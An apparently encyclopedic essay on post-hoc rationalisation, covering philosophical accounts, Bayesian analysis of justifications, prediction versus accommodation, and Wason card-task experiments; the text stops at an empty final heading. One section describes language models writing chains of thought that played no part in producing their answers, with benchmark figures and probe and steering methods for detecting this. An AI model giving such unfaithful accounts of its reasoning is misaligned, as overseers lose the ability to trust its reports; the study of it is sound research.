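# Post-hoc rationalisation: when justifications are produced faster than they are tested

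## Reasoning, rationalising and checking

Post-hoc rationalisation means reaching a conclusion on one basis, then producing different reasons and presenting them as the basis. Philosophers have long treated it as a problem about what makes a belief justified, and psychologists as a habit of ordinary judgement. AI researchers have become interested more recently, because language models explain their answers and those explanations may have little to do with how the models produced the answers.

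Suppose a web shop's server crashes at two in the morning, and Ana, the engineer on call, immediately blames yesterday's software release. When her manager asks why, she gives three good reasons, all of them true: the release went out nine hours before the crash, it changed the code that handles memory, and a similar release brought the server down last spring. She could test her explanation in five minutes by putting the old version on a spare machine, replaying the night's traffic and seeing whether the machine crashes anyway, but she never does. When a colleague mentions the next morning that the disk was full, Ana answers that the release must have filled it.

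People who complain about cases like this tend to run three claims together:

- Ana's conclusion came before her reasons, which is a claim about causes.
- She never tested the reasons, which is a claim about evidence.
- The reasons then held the conclusion in place, so that a full disk became one more thing the release explained. This is a claim about what happened next.

Each of these can be true without the other two. If Ana guesses first and then finds her three reasons, but runs the test and drops the idea when the old version crashes too, her conclusion came before her reasons but did little harm. Her colleague Ben might read the logs for an hour with no theory in mind, conclude from them that the release is to blame, skip the test, and give up the idea as soon as he hears about the disk. His conclusion came from his reasons, though he never tested it. Carla also reasons from the logs,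 but she runs the test, and the old version doesn't crash. A week later she learns that the spare machine had the wrong settings, which makes the result worthless. If she still blames the release because the story about memory makes sense to her, she is relying on the explanation after losing the evidence for it. Experimenters have mostly studied the three separately, in people and in language models, and a finding about one doesn't establish the others.

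### Rationalisation and its near relations

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, build their account around Dana, who buys a newspaper and by mistake gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it. She thinks that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that last week's papers were wet anyway, and that everybody keeps the money when the error is in their favour. If she had watched a stranger do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her wish to keep the money, which appears in none of her arguments, makes her favour the conclusion and lowers the standard an argument has to meet before she accepts it.

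Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two questions for spotting rationalisation. Would the person have stayed about as confident without these particular justifications, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying the belief? And would she have found the justifications too weak if she had not preferred the conclusion? Two yes answers suggest rationalisation but do not define it, since even a strongly motivated thinker sometimes abandons a conclusion because she can find nothing plausible to say for it, and sometimes finds reasons that would satisfy anyone. The questions are also hard to answer in practice, including about oneself.

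Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account is narrower than the definition at the start. It requires a distorting factor, which makes a person favour a conclusion but isn't good grounds for it. Ana may have no such factor, since a hunch formed over years of server crashes is respectable grounds, and looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often permissible. On the wider definition, she still rationalises if she says her three reasons convinced her when the hunch did. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) starts from actions. A person does something and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. Schwitzgebel and Ellis include that case in their account, because rationalising an act involves rationalising some belief about it, for instance that it was permissible.

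A person can be rationalising however sound the justification is, as Schwitzgebel noted in *What is "Rationalization"?* (2007). The fault lies in the link between the belief and the reasons given for it. He later wrote in *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) that the causes of the belief are "very different from the rational grounds" that the believer offers.

Philosophers call that link the basing relation: it holds when a reason is one for which the person actually holds the belief. On most analyses, this requires the reason to cause the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes the best-known objection, which Keith Lehrer raised in 1971. A lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders because of a card reading. He then works through a complicated argument from the evidence and recognises that it shows the man's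 innocence. But he so badly wants one killer to answer for all eight deaths that the argument alone would never have convinced him, and he believes in the man's innocence only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the argument nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer does not know if the cards alone fix his belief. Both sides can grant that the argument is good, so a judge who wants to know whether the client did it can examine the argument and ignore the lawyer's psychology.

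Several other failings resemble rationalisation, and one person can show more than one at once. Lying is the easiest to distinguish from it, because a liar does not believe what he says. Ana would be lying if she blamed the release while knowing that she had pulled out the wrong cable. A rationaliser has to accept, at least for the moment, that the reasons support the belief.

Confabulation is sincere too, since it means stating false reasons or facts without intending to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, whose brain damage impairs his memory. He has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. Asked how he can already have four children, he says he adopted them, which is untrue. The adoption story defends his earlier answer, much as a rationalisation would, but he was not defending anything when he said "four months". Bortolotti would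 replace "false" in the definition with "ill-grounded", because a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. A rationalisation, by contrast, can consist entirely of well-supported facts, as Ana's does.

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion influences a person's thinking. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes people who want to believe they will do well academically and who therefore recall more of their past successes than their failures. She argued that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The wish can influence thinking while the question is still open, whereas rationalisation begins with an answer already chosen or at least favoured. Rationalisation, on the wider definition, also doesn't require a wish, as Ana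 may not care which component failed.

Confirmation bias concerns how people gather and weigh evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for unwitting selectivity, as opposed to an attorney's deliberate case-building, and stresses that it occurs even when people have no stake in the answer. If Ana searches the logs only for memory errors, she shows confirmation bias whether or not she gives anyone a reason. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. In an example from *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president and, after he wins, concludes that his chances in August were at least 80%.

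### Justification and verification

A justification is the set of reasons that someone states in support of a conclusion, whether or not those reasons produced it. The question "why?" can ask what led to a choice or what good reasons there are for it. Bortolotti separates these meanings using imaginary shoppers who each pick one pair of stockings from a row of four identical pairs and say that it was the brightest. If a shopper's choice depended on the pair's position in the row, she has explained it wrongly, since brightness had nothing to do with it. If she was instead trying to give a good reason for the choice, she has still failed, because no pair was brighter than the others.

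Verification is a procedure whose result would probably have been different if the conclusion were false. Ana's five-minute test qualifies because the old version should survive the replayed traffic if the release caused the crash, and should probably crash too if something else did. Her three reasons give her conclusion some support, since servers do tend to fail after changes, but they don't verify it, because each would have been just as true if the disk had caused the crash. Nickerson explains this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence for or against the claim, however well it fits. People often consider only how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis, without asking how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were wrong.

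A longer justification is not a stronger check, as a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960 shows. The experimenter gives a person the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. The person may propose further triplets, and the experimenter says whether each one obeys the rule. People typically guess something like "successive even numbers" and then try triplets that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 or 20-22-24. If the rule is actually "numbers increasing in size", every such triplet will get a yes, and even a hundred of them will not reveal the mistake. Trying 3-5-7 would reveal it, because the experimenter would say yes to a triplet that breaks the guessed rule. Nickerson argues that a serious but failed attempt to show that a hypothesis is wrong supports it better than any number of examples chosen because they fit.

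Length can even count against an argument. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% (0.95^10). Writing out more steps does help when it exposes each one to inspection. For example, a mathematician may expand a proof to many times its length so that a proof-checking program can check every line. The verification then comes from the program, which rejects a bad step however persuasive the surrounding prose is.

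### What a language model writes and what it computes

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Developers set its internal numbers, often billions of them, by training it to predict huge amounts of existing writing, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To write, it picks a token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

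A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as its working before it gives an answer. Reasoning models routinely produce such text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes them as specially trained relatives of ordinary language models that were still a novelty in 2024. By May 2026, a reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The working can be useful because each new token depends on the text so far, so a written intermediate result can feed into later steps. But the original question also remains in the text, so a model can compute an answer directly from the question and then write working that played no part in it. A pre-committed answer is one already determined inside the model before it writes its chain of thought.

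Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a model asked for 17 times 24 retrieves 408 from training and writes out a multiplication it never used, its reasoning is unfaithful even though the answer is correct. A model that does work through the multiplication can be faithful and still get the answer wrong, for example by taking 17 times 4 to be 58, adding it to 340 and answering 398.

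Both combinations are common. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts judge chains of thought that four models had written for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. The 1,183 cases fell out like this:

| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the working unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. These proportions may not hold for newer models, since those tested included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the systems of late 2026. The experts could not observe what the models had computed, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanation.

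Probes and steering are ways of looking inside. As a model processes each token, it passes the text through a series of layers, and at each layer its activity amounts to a long list of numbers, *x*. A researcher puts some hundreds of yes-or-no questions to the model, records *x* just before the chain of thought begins, and notes which answer the model eventually gives. She then fits a probe, a simple classifier that gives every number in the list a weight:

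*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *w* · *x* is the weighted sum, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so that *p* estimates the probability that the answer will be yes. If the probe also predicts well on questions it was not fitted on, information about the answer was present before the model wrote any of its working. Accurate prediction does not show that the model uses this information.

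Steering tests whether the direction *w* that the probe found has a causal effect on the model's answer. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of *w* to its activity, replacing *x* with *x* + α*w*. The size of α sets how strong the push is, and its sign sets whether the push is towards yes or no. If the answers flip more often as the push grows, activity along *w* can affect the answer. The researcher can also read the new chain of thought to see whether it supports or contradicts the altered answer. Too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Even a moderate push may alter other things, such as the facts the model retrieves about the question, so a model whose answer flipped may be reasoning faithfully from facts that the steering corrupted.

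## What a justification is worth as evidence

A person who reads a justification can seldom look inside whoever, or whatever, wrote it. Ana's manager has only her three reasons for blaming the release. Now that he has heard them, how much more firmly should he believe that it caused the crash? Here is an argument that he should hardly move:

1. An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.
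2. A skilled justifier will produce a good case for a claim whether it is true or false.
3. A good case is therefore almost as likely to turn up for a false claim as for a true one, so the mere existence of a good case supports the claim very little.

Nickerson applied the likelihood ratio to facts such as the timing of the release, while this argument applies it to the fact that Ana came up with a good case at all. The doubtful step is the one about skilled justifiers. It is only partly true, and how far it holds depends on the reader as well as the writer. A manager who knows how the server handles memory will find fewer bad cases convincing, so he will accept fewer false claims. In mathematics the step fails altogether for a reader who can check proofs, because nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement.

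The conclusion is also narrow, because the facts cited in a justification keep whatever weight they have on their own. The release did change the code that handles memory, and that is some evidence no matter who points it out.

### Working out the numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In its odds form it is:

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | claim true) / P(*E* | claim false)

*E* is the evidence and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a belief of 50%, and odds of 19 to 1 to a belief of 95%. Suppose that the manager starts at even odds on the release. With invented but plausible figures, three kinds of evidence would move him like this:

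| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing case from someone who can defend almost anything | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A convincing case from someone who usually fails to defend false claims | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| A passed test | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |

The manager might read the same words in the 51% case as in the 83% case. The cases differ in how often Ana would have come up with an equally good explanation if the disk had been at fault. He can't learn that from her explanation, so he would have to look at her record, for example by reviewing old crashes whose causes later became clear and counting how often she had argued well for the wrong one.

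A failure to make a convincing case for a claim is also evidence against it. Suppose a manager thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an employee who can defend almost anything fails to defend it convincingly. If she would fail 5% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the manager's belief should fall to 33%. A convincing defence would have raised it only to about 51%.

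A convincing case from someone who can defend almost anything is such weak evidence that it would take 55 of them, from people who had not influenced one another, to match one passed test. Even a passed test leaves an unlikely claim in doubt. If the manager had begun by giving the release a 10% chance, a passed test would raise his estimate to 68%, and one such case would raise it to 10.5%.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the extreme case in which false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones. He reasons that being convinced by an argument would then be no evidence that it is true. If someone gave him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made complete sense and refuse to change his mind. This policy is sensible for someone who knows he is a poor judge of the subject. But an archaeologist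 who has spent decades on the period can tell many of the bad arguments from the good ones, so she would lose information by adopting it.

### Counting the attempts

How often a false claim gets a convincing defence also depends on how many times somebody tries. Suppose that only one attempt in ten to defend a false claim comes out convincing. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so twenty attempts yield at least one convincing case about 88% of the time. Suppose also that half of all attempts to defend a true claim succeed. A reader who starts at even odds, sees only the best attempt and finds it convincing should then believe the following:

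| Attempts made | Chance of a convincing case if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

If she doesn't know how many attempts there were, she can't tell whether the claim is 83% or 53% likely to be true, and rereading the case will not help. Seeing all twenty attempts would help her far more, since a true claim should yield about ten convincing cases and a false one about two. If only one of the twenty convinced her, the odds against the claim would be about 14,000 to 1. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. One author's attempts tend to share ideas, so twenty may amount to fewer independent ones, but extra attempts still weaken the best one as evidence.

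Statisticians meet the same problem when they search data for patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a study, described by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1959, that looked for links between infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits, such as nail biting. The researchers found several high correlations, but they had examined so many experiences that some correlations were likely to appear by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a hundred unrelated pairs would yield about five significant correlations. Cohen and Jensen, in *Overfitting Explained*, traced a common fault in model-building programs to this mistake. These programs pick the best of several candidate components but test it as if it were the only candidate, so they add components they should leave out.

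When researchers preregister a study, they publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers know how many attempts to expect. Ordinary justifications have no such record. Ana may have considered the network and the power supply, then settled on the release because it was the one she could argue for, perhaps without noticing. A language model can write twenty defences of a claim in a few minutes, and whoever asked for them can pass on only the best one.

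### Filtered evidence

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky examined a related problem, the selection of facts within a single case, in three short essays from September 2007. In *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. Various signs bear on which one, such as a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to carry than empty ones. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out any that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes before she writes that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

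If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number, but the arguer would have written the same sentence. His sentence is therefore evidence of which owner paid more. It is evidence about the diamond only if the two are linked, for example because owners with better boxes tend to bid higher, and the arguments he later writes above it can't change that. Yudkowsky applies the point to a driver whose brakes squeal and who looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing, because repairs cost money. The driver's chances of survival depend on the rule that selected his conclusion, which was to avoid all expensive repairs, and finding better reasons for the conclusion would not improve them.

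In the sequel, *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes the two procedures as forward and backward flow. The inquirer starts from the evidence without knowing what she will conclude, while the arguer starts from the conclusion and has yet to find out which arguments to write down. Yudkowsky points out that a person who reasons forward cannot expect, on average, to end up more confident than she began, because if she could foresee the change she should already have made it. The manager's figures are consistent with this. Before Ana speaks, he has a 92.5% chance of hearing a convincing case and rising to 51%, and a 7.5% chance of hearing none and falling to 33%, which averages out at the 50% he started with.

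The blue stamp is still evidence, even though the arguer chose to mention it. A buyer who can examine the boxes can add up the signs herself, but one who can't needs to know how the arguer decided what to report. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* shows why with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, landing on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of 89%. If his rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16 (8/128), a probability of 6%.

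He finds the same dependence in the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money. The host then opens another door, reveals an empty room and lets her switch to the remaining door. If the host always opens an empty door that she did not choose, switching wins two times in three. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when she has already picked the money, switching always loses.

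A listener who knows that an arguer is selecting his evidence can still learn from him. Replying to a reader of the essay, Yudkowsky worked out how her belief that the diamond is in box B should change as the arguer talks. It should rise with each sign he mentions, since each one rules out the possibility that he had already run out. When he stops, it should drop sharply, because she now knows he has no more. She should compare the case he made with the case that someone of his skill would have made if the diamond were in box B.

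Courts handle the problem by having an arguer on each side, so that somebody has a motive to bring up every piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. He is less hopeful about questions with many possible answers, where neither side may have a motive to propose the true one.

### Evidence predicted and evidence fitted

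When Ana's colleague mentioned the full disk, she answered that the release must have filled it. Suppose that the night before, she had instead predicted that the disk would be full if her theory was right. Her theory and the state of the disk would be the same in both cases, but most people would find the prediction more impressive. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it should impress them more.

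Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, uses the now-standard definitions. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but philosophers often count it as a successful prediction of the theory because he seems not to have used it in constructing the theory.

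William Whewell, a Victorian scientist and philosopher, held that a theory's surprising predictions could not come true by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing the ignorant. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his 1921 book on probability, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes thought that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other ground for it in earlier knowledge. That ground strengthens the hypothesis, and a mere guess is no stronger for having been made before the data were seen. The philosopher Peter Lipton used to ask audiences at his talks to vote on whether prediction carries special weight. Most voters favoured prediction, and a large minority thought it made no difference.

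Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, rejects an argument that only a prediction puts a theory to the test. He illustrates the argument with his sons. Jacob shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bull's-eye, while Jonah shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow. Jacob deserves more credit as an archer, but Lipton says that applying this to theories confuses the theory with the theorist. A scientist who builds a theory to fit known data runs no risk of embarrassment, since she would have built a different theory if the data had been different. But different data would have refuted the theory she did build just as surely as they would have refuted a theory that predicted the actual data.

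Data can sometimes support a hypothesis built to fit them, although some philosophers have gone further than Whewell and denied this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. A teacher averages her students' SAT scores and proposes that the result is the class average. She derived the hypothesis entirely from the data, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false. Her calculation is a verification in the sense used here, even though the hypothesis came afterwards.

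Few philosophers now defend anything stronger than weak predictivism, the view that a hypothesis's success in predicting its data is a sign of some other good feature, which a reader may be unable to see directly. Patrick Maher's coin example, from 1988, suggests one such feature. One man watches 99 coin flips, recites the apparently random results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another gives the same list of 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Anyone would sooner trust the second man, because his chance of getting those 99 right by luck was 1 in 2^99, so he almost certainly has a reliable method. Marc Lange later altered the example so that the 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two men then seem about equally credible on the hundredth flip, because anyone can see the pattern that makes the forecast reasonable.

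Lipton's own proposed explanation is fudging. A scientist who already has the data may, perhaps without realising it, complicate her theory to fit an awkward result. If she does not yet know the result, she has no idea which complication to add, so she keeps the theory simple. He compares this with a drug trial in which the doctors judge better because they do not know which patients received the drug.

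Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the worry a mathematical form. Measurements contain random error, so even a good theory should not match them perfectly. A theorist who forces a closer match has overfitted, which means that her theory describes the errors as well as the pattern and will forecast badly. They use a score, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

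score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parts in the model. With natural logarithms, an extra part is worth including only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Ana adds a part of this kind to her explanation when she says that the release filled the disk. Her explanation then fits one more fact, but the addition may do nothing more unless it also leads her to expect something else she can check.

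Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny built her theory after seeing only some of the data and then predicted the rest accurately, while Annie saw all of it before building hers. If a reader can calculate the scores of both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, and so to expect better forecasts from her. They suggest that accommodation, Annie's method, is defective only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting.

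Roger White defended a stronger position in 2003. He, too, compared the theorist to an archer, who aims at the truth with more or less skill. Her theory's fit with the data is evidence that she aims well, and therefore that the theory is right, only if she did not design it to fit the data. White held that successful prediction would keep this advantage even for a reader who knew everything the scientific community knew. Nobody can fully know how reliable their instruments and standards for judging evidence are, he argued, and a successful prediction is further evidence that they work.

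In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who passes off data she already had as a prediction. Her lie seems to undermine her results, and they observe that this reaction makes sense only if accommodating known data supports a theory less than prediction does. Weak predictivism can explain the reaction. Readers use the order of events to judge what they cannot inspect, such as whether she fudged, and she has lied about that order.

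Other hidden features can favour accommodation. Dellsén argues that data are less likely to be fraudulent when a scientist builds a hypothesis around them, because she can change the hypothesis to fit, whereas a scientist committed to a hypothesis may be tempted to fake the data that would confirm it. Accommodation can have this advantage while prediction has its own, and which matters more depends on whether the reader has more reason to worry about the theory or about the data.

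### The objection from the genetic fallacy

Someone could object that all of this judges reasons by their origins, which textbooks call the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) gives the example of public smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to introduce one, and the tobacco industry pointed this out when Western governments later considered their own. But German scientists had been among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and their finding was true regardless of their government's politics. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the modern form of the charge to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished the context of discovering an idea from the context of justifying it. A proof can be valid even if the mathematician thought of the theorem in a dream or set out to prove it because a rival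 doubted it.

The objection is right about proofs, but only to the extent that the reader can check them. A reader who has checked every line of a proof, or had a proof-checking program do it, knows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, and learning what prompted the author adds nothing. If she has checked only some of the lines, her confidence in the others depends on the author's care and honesty, so the author's motives and methods are relevant.

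In the earlier figures, a person who can defend almost anything gives a convincing case for 90% of false claims. Suppose a reader spots the flaw in half of those cases and never rejects a good one. She then finds the case convincing for only 45% of false claims, so a case that survives her scrutiny raises her belief in the claim from 50% to 68%. If she spots nine flaws in ten, she is convinced of only 9% of false claims, and her belief rises to 91%. If she spots every flaw, no false claim gets past her, and she can disregard the author's skill.

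Arguments about the world are harder to check than proofs, because a reader can confirm every statement in them and still reach a wrong conclusion. No further fact can overturn a conclusion that follows from true premises, but Ana's three reasons only make the release more likely, and an unmentioned fact, such as a full disk, can cancel them. Checking an argument like hers therefore includes checking that the author left out nothing important. That is usually the part a reader is least able to check, so how the author selected the evidence matters even when every statement is true.

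The origin of a belief can also count in its favour. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that start from the best explanation of why a belief exists and conclude that the belief is probably true. If ten people who don't know one another all report a fire on the same street, the best explanation is usually that there is a fire.

People can misuse the point about filtering to dismiss whatever they dislike, and Yudkowsky warns against this in two essays. Calling an opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument, and someone who wants to keep her opinion can always make it. He thinks people should discount an argument for filtering mainly when they first hear about a dispute and know only one side. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has usually followed the dispute for some time and already knows her own side's best points. She has no reason to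 think her opponent is hiding more evidence in her favour, so she should give the facts he mentions their full weight.

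## Conclusions that come before reasons: experiments with people

Ana's explanation would read the same whether her three reasons led her to blame the release or she found them afterwards. To tell the difference, psychologists have to know something about a choice that the person explaining it doesn't know, or change the choice and see what happens to the reasons. One long line of experiments uses a four-card puzzle published in 1966 by Peter Wason, who also devised the 2-4-6 task.

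### Four cards and a rule

An experimenter lays out four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter gives a rule, "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and asks a person which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. The correct answer is A and 7, because the A might have another number on its back and the 7 might have an A. The D is irrelevant, and so is the 3, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Lucas (2007) reports in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* that fewer than 10% of people choose correctly. Most choose A and 3, or A alone.

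Choosing the 3 looks like an attempt to confirm the rule. In 1973 the psychologists Jonathan Evans and J. S. Lynch tested that interpretation by putting "not" into the rule, which changes the cards that matter:

| Card | Could it break "If A, then 3"? | Could it break "If A, then not 3"? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, with any number but 3 on its back | Yes, with a 3 on its back |
| D | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes, with an A on its back |
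| 7 | Yes, with an A on its back | No |

With the second rule, people mostly went on choosing A and 3, although someone trying to confirm it would choose A and 7, since an A with a 7 fits it. People seemed to pick whichever cards the rule mentioned, a habit psychologists call matching bias. This habit happens to produce the right answer for the second rule.

Wason and Evans (1975) then gave people both kinds of rule and asked them to explain their choices. When the rule contained "not", people who chose A and 3 explained that these cards could prove the rule false, which is correct. When it didn't, they chose the same cards and explained that these could prove the rule true. If they had chosen cards for the "not" rule by looking for a counterexample, they should have looked for one with the other rule too. Wason and Evans concluded that people had unconsciously chosen the cards that matched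 the letter and number named in the rule, and that their explanations were rationalisations.

A more charitable account is that people may reason sincerely in both cases because they think proving a rule and disproving it are equally good tests. But it would then be a coincidence that two different lines of reasoning kept leading to the cards named in the rule.

In 1976 Evans and Wason told separate groups that different solutions to a reasoning problem were correct, and asked people to justify the solution they were given instead of choosing their own. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had, and were generally very confident in those reasons. Even though they were ordinary volunteers, not skilled arguers, they could defend wrong answers about as readily as a right one, so their confidence was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

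The experiment provides less evidence about how people reach their own answers. The experimenter told participants that the solution was right, which gave them a reasonable ground for believing it, and instructed them to justify it. They showed that people can give reasons for an answer they did not work out. Finding out whether people do the same after choosing for themselves requires a different kind of evidence.

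### Whether deliberation changes the choice

Evans developed these findings into a two-stage theory. First, quick and unconscious processes make some cards seem relevant. Conscious reasoning follows, but on the selection task it only justifies choosing them. If he was right, people should think mainly about the cards they end up choosing, and their thinking should not affect the choice.

In 1996 he asked people to keep a mouse pointer on whichever card they were considering. The pointer spent longer on the cards they chose, sometimes by as much as 13 seconds. Maxwell Roberts objected in 1998 that people could look at a card and reject it before the pointer got there, forget to move the pointer while they were thinking, or hesitate over a card just before clicking on it. The difference disappeared when he redesigned the task to remove these distortions, and it reversed when he asked people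 to mark the cards they did not want.

In *Inspection times and the selection task*, Ball, Gale and colleagues (2003) replaced the mouse with an eye tracker. People looked longer at the cards they chose, but Lucas, who worked on the research, puts the difference at only about a third of a second in the version with the fewest distortions. She suspected people might be thinking up justifications while rereading the rule, so she took the rule away before showing the cards. The difference was still about a third of a second, and she concluded that rationalisation on this task is very fast.

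In a study published with Linden Ball in 2005, she had thirty students solve four versions of the problem aloud to find out what they were thinking about. She excluded anything they said while announcing their final choices, because it would have inflated the count for the chosen cards. On average, the students mentioned the visible side of a chosen card 1.5 times and the visible side of a rejected card 0.5 times. They mentioned the hidden side about once for a chosen card and 0.2 times for a rejected one. When they speculated about what was on the back, 64% of their remarks were about a letter or number named in the rule, 35% were about its absence, such as "not a 3", and fewer than 1% were about any other specific value. The pattern held when she required another thirty students to say yes or no to every card.

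Evans's theory predicts all of this, but it would also be true of someone who was reasoning badly. A student might consider the 3, think that an A on the back would support the rule, and choose the card for that reason. She too would look at the 3 for longer and talk about what was behind it, so counting mentions can't establish whether the thought or the choice came first.

A better test compares cards that attract the same attention but play different logical roles. Evans and Ball (2010) made this comparison in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* by reanalysing the eye-tracking data from 2003. People looked at the cards named in the rule for roughly equal times, yet how often they chose each card depended strongly on what the rule implied about it. A card had to get attention to be chosen, but attention was not enough. Although Evans had argued since the 1970s that reasoning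 on this task mostly justified choices already made, he and Ball concluded that reasoning does affect which cards people choose.

The experiment in which Lucas took the rule away supports the same conclusion. When the rule began "If there is an A", her students looked at the A for an average of 3.0 seconds and chose it 87% of the time. When it began "If there is not an A", they looked for 4.3 seconds and chose it 52% of the time. If their choice had depended only on how much the card caught their attention, they should have looked at it longer under the first rule. The extra time under the second rule is easier to explain if they were working something out, and sometimes deciding against the card. There were only thirty students, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact figures.

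Roberts and Elizabeth Newton (2001) allowed people two seconds per card and found that they matched slightly more than people with unlimited time, which suggests that reflection overturns some first choices. The people with unlimited time were not significantly better at finding the correct answer. When Aidan Feeney and Simon Handley (2000) added a second rule, that a card with an L has a 3 on the other side, fewer people chose the 3. People had apparently considered what might be on its back. Lucas replies that the extra rule changes the problem by casting doubt on the first one, so it may prompt reasoning that the usual version does not.

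The standard "mistake" may also be sensible outside the laboratory. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have argued since 1994 that people choose the cards likely to tell them most, and that most things named in everyday rules are rare. Suppose Ana wants to know whether servers running a certain release crash. Her company has thousands of servers, but few run that release and few have crashed. Examining the crashed servers, which correspond to the 3, will usually teach her more than checking the release on the thousands that are working, which correspond to the 7. Someone who picks the 3 out of a habit that works well elsewhere may explain the choice poorly even if it was not a foolish one.

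### Influences that people do not report

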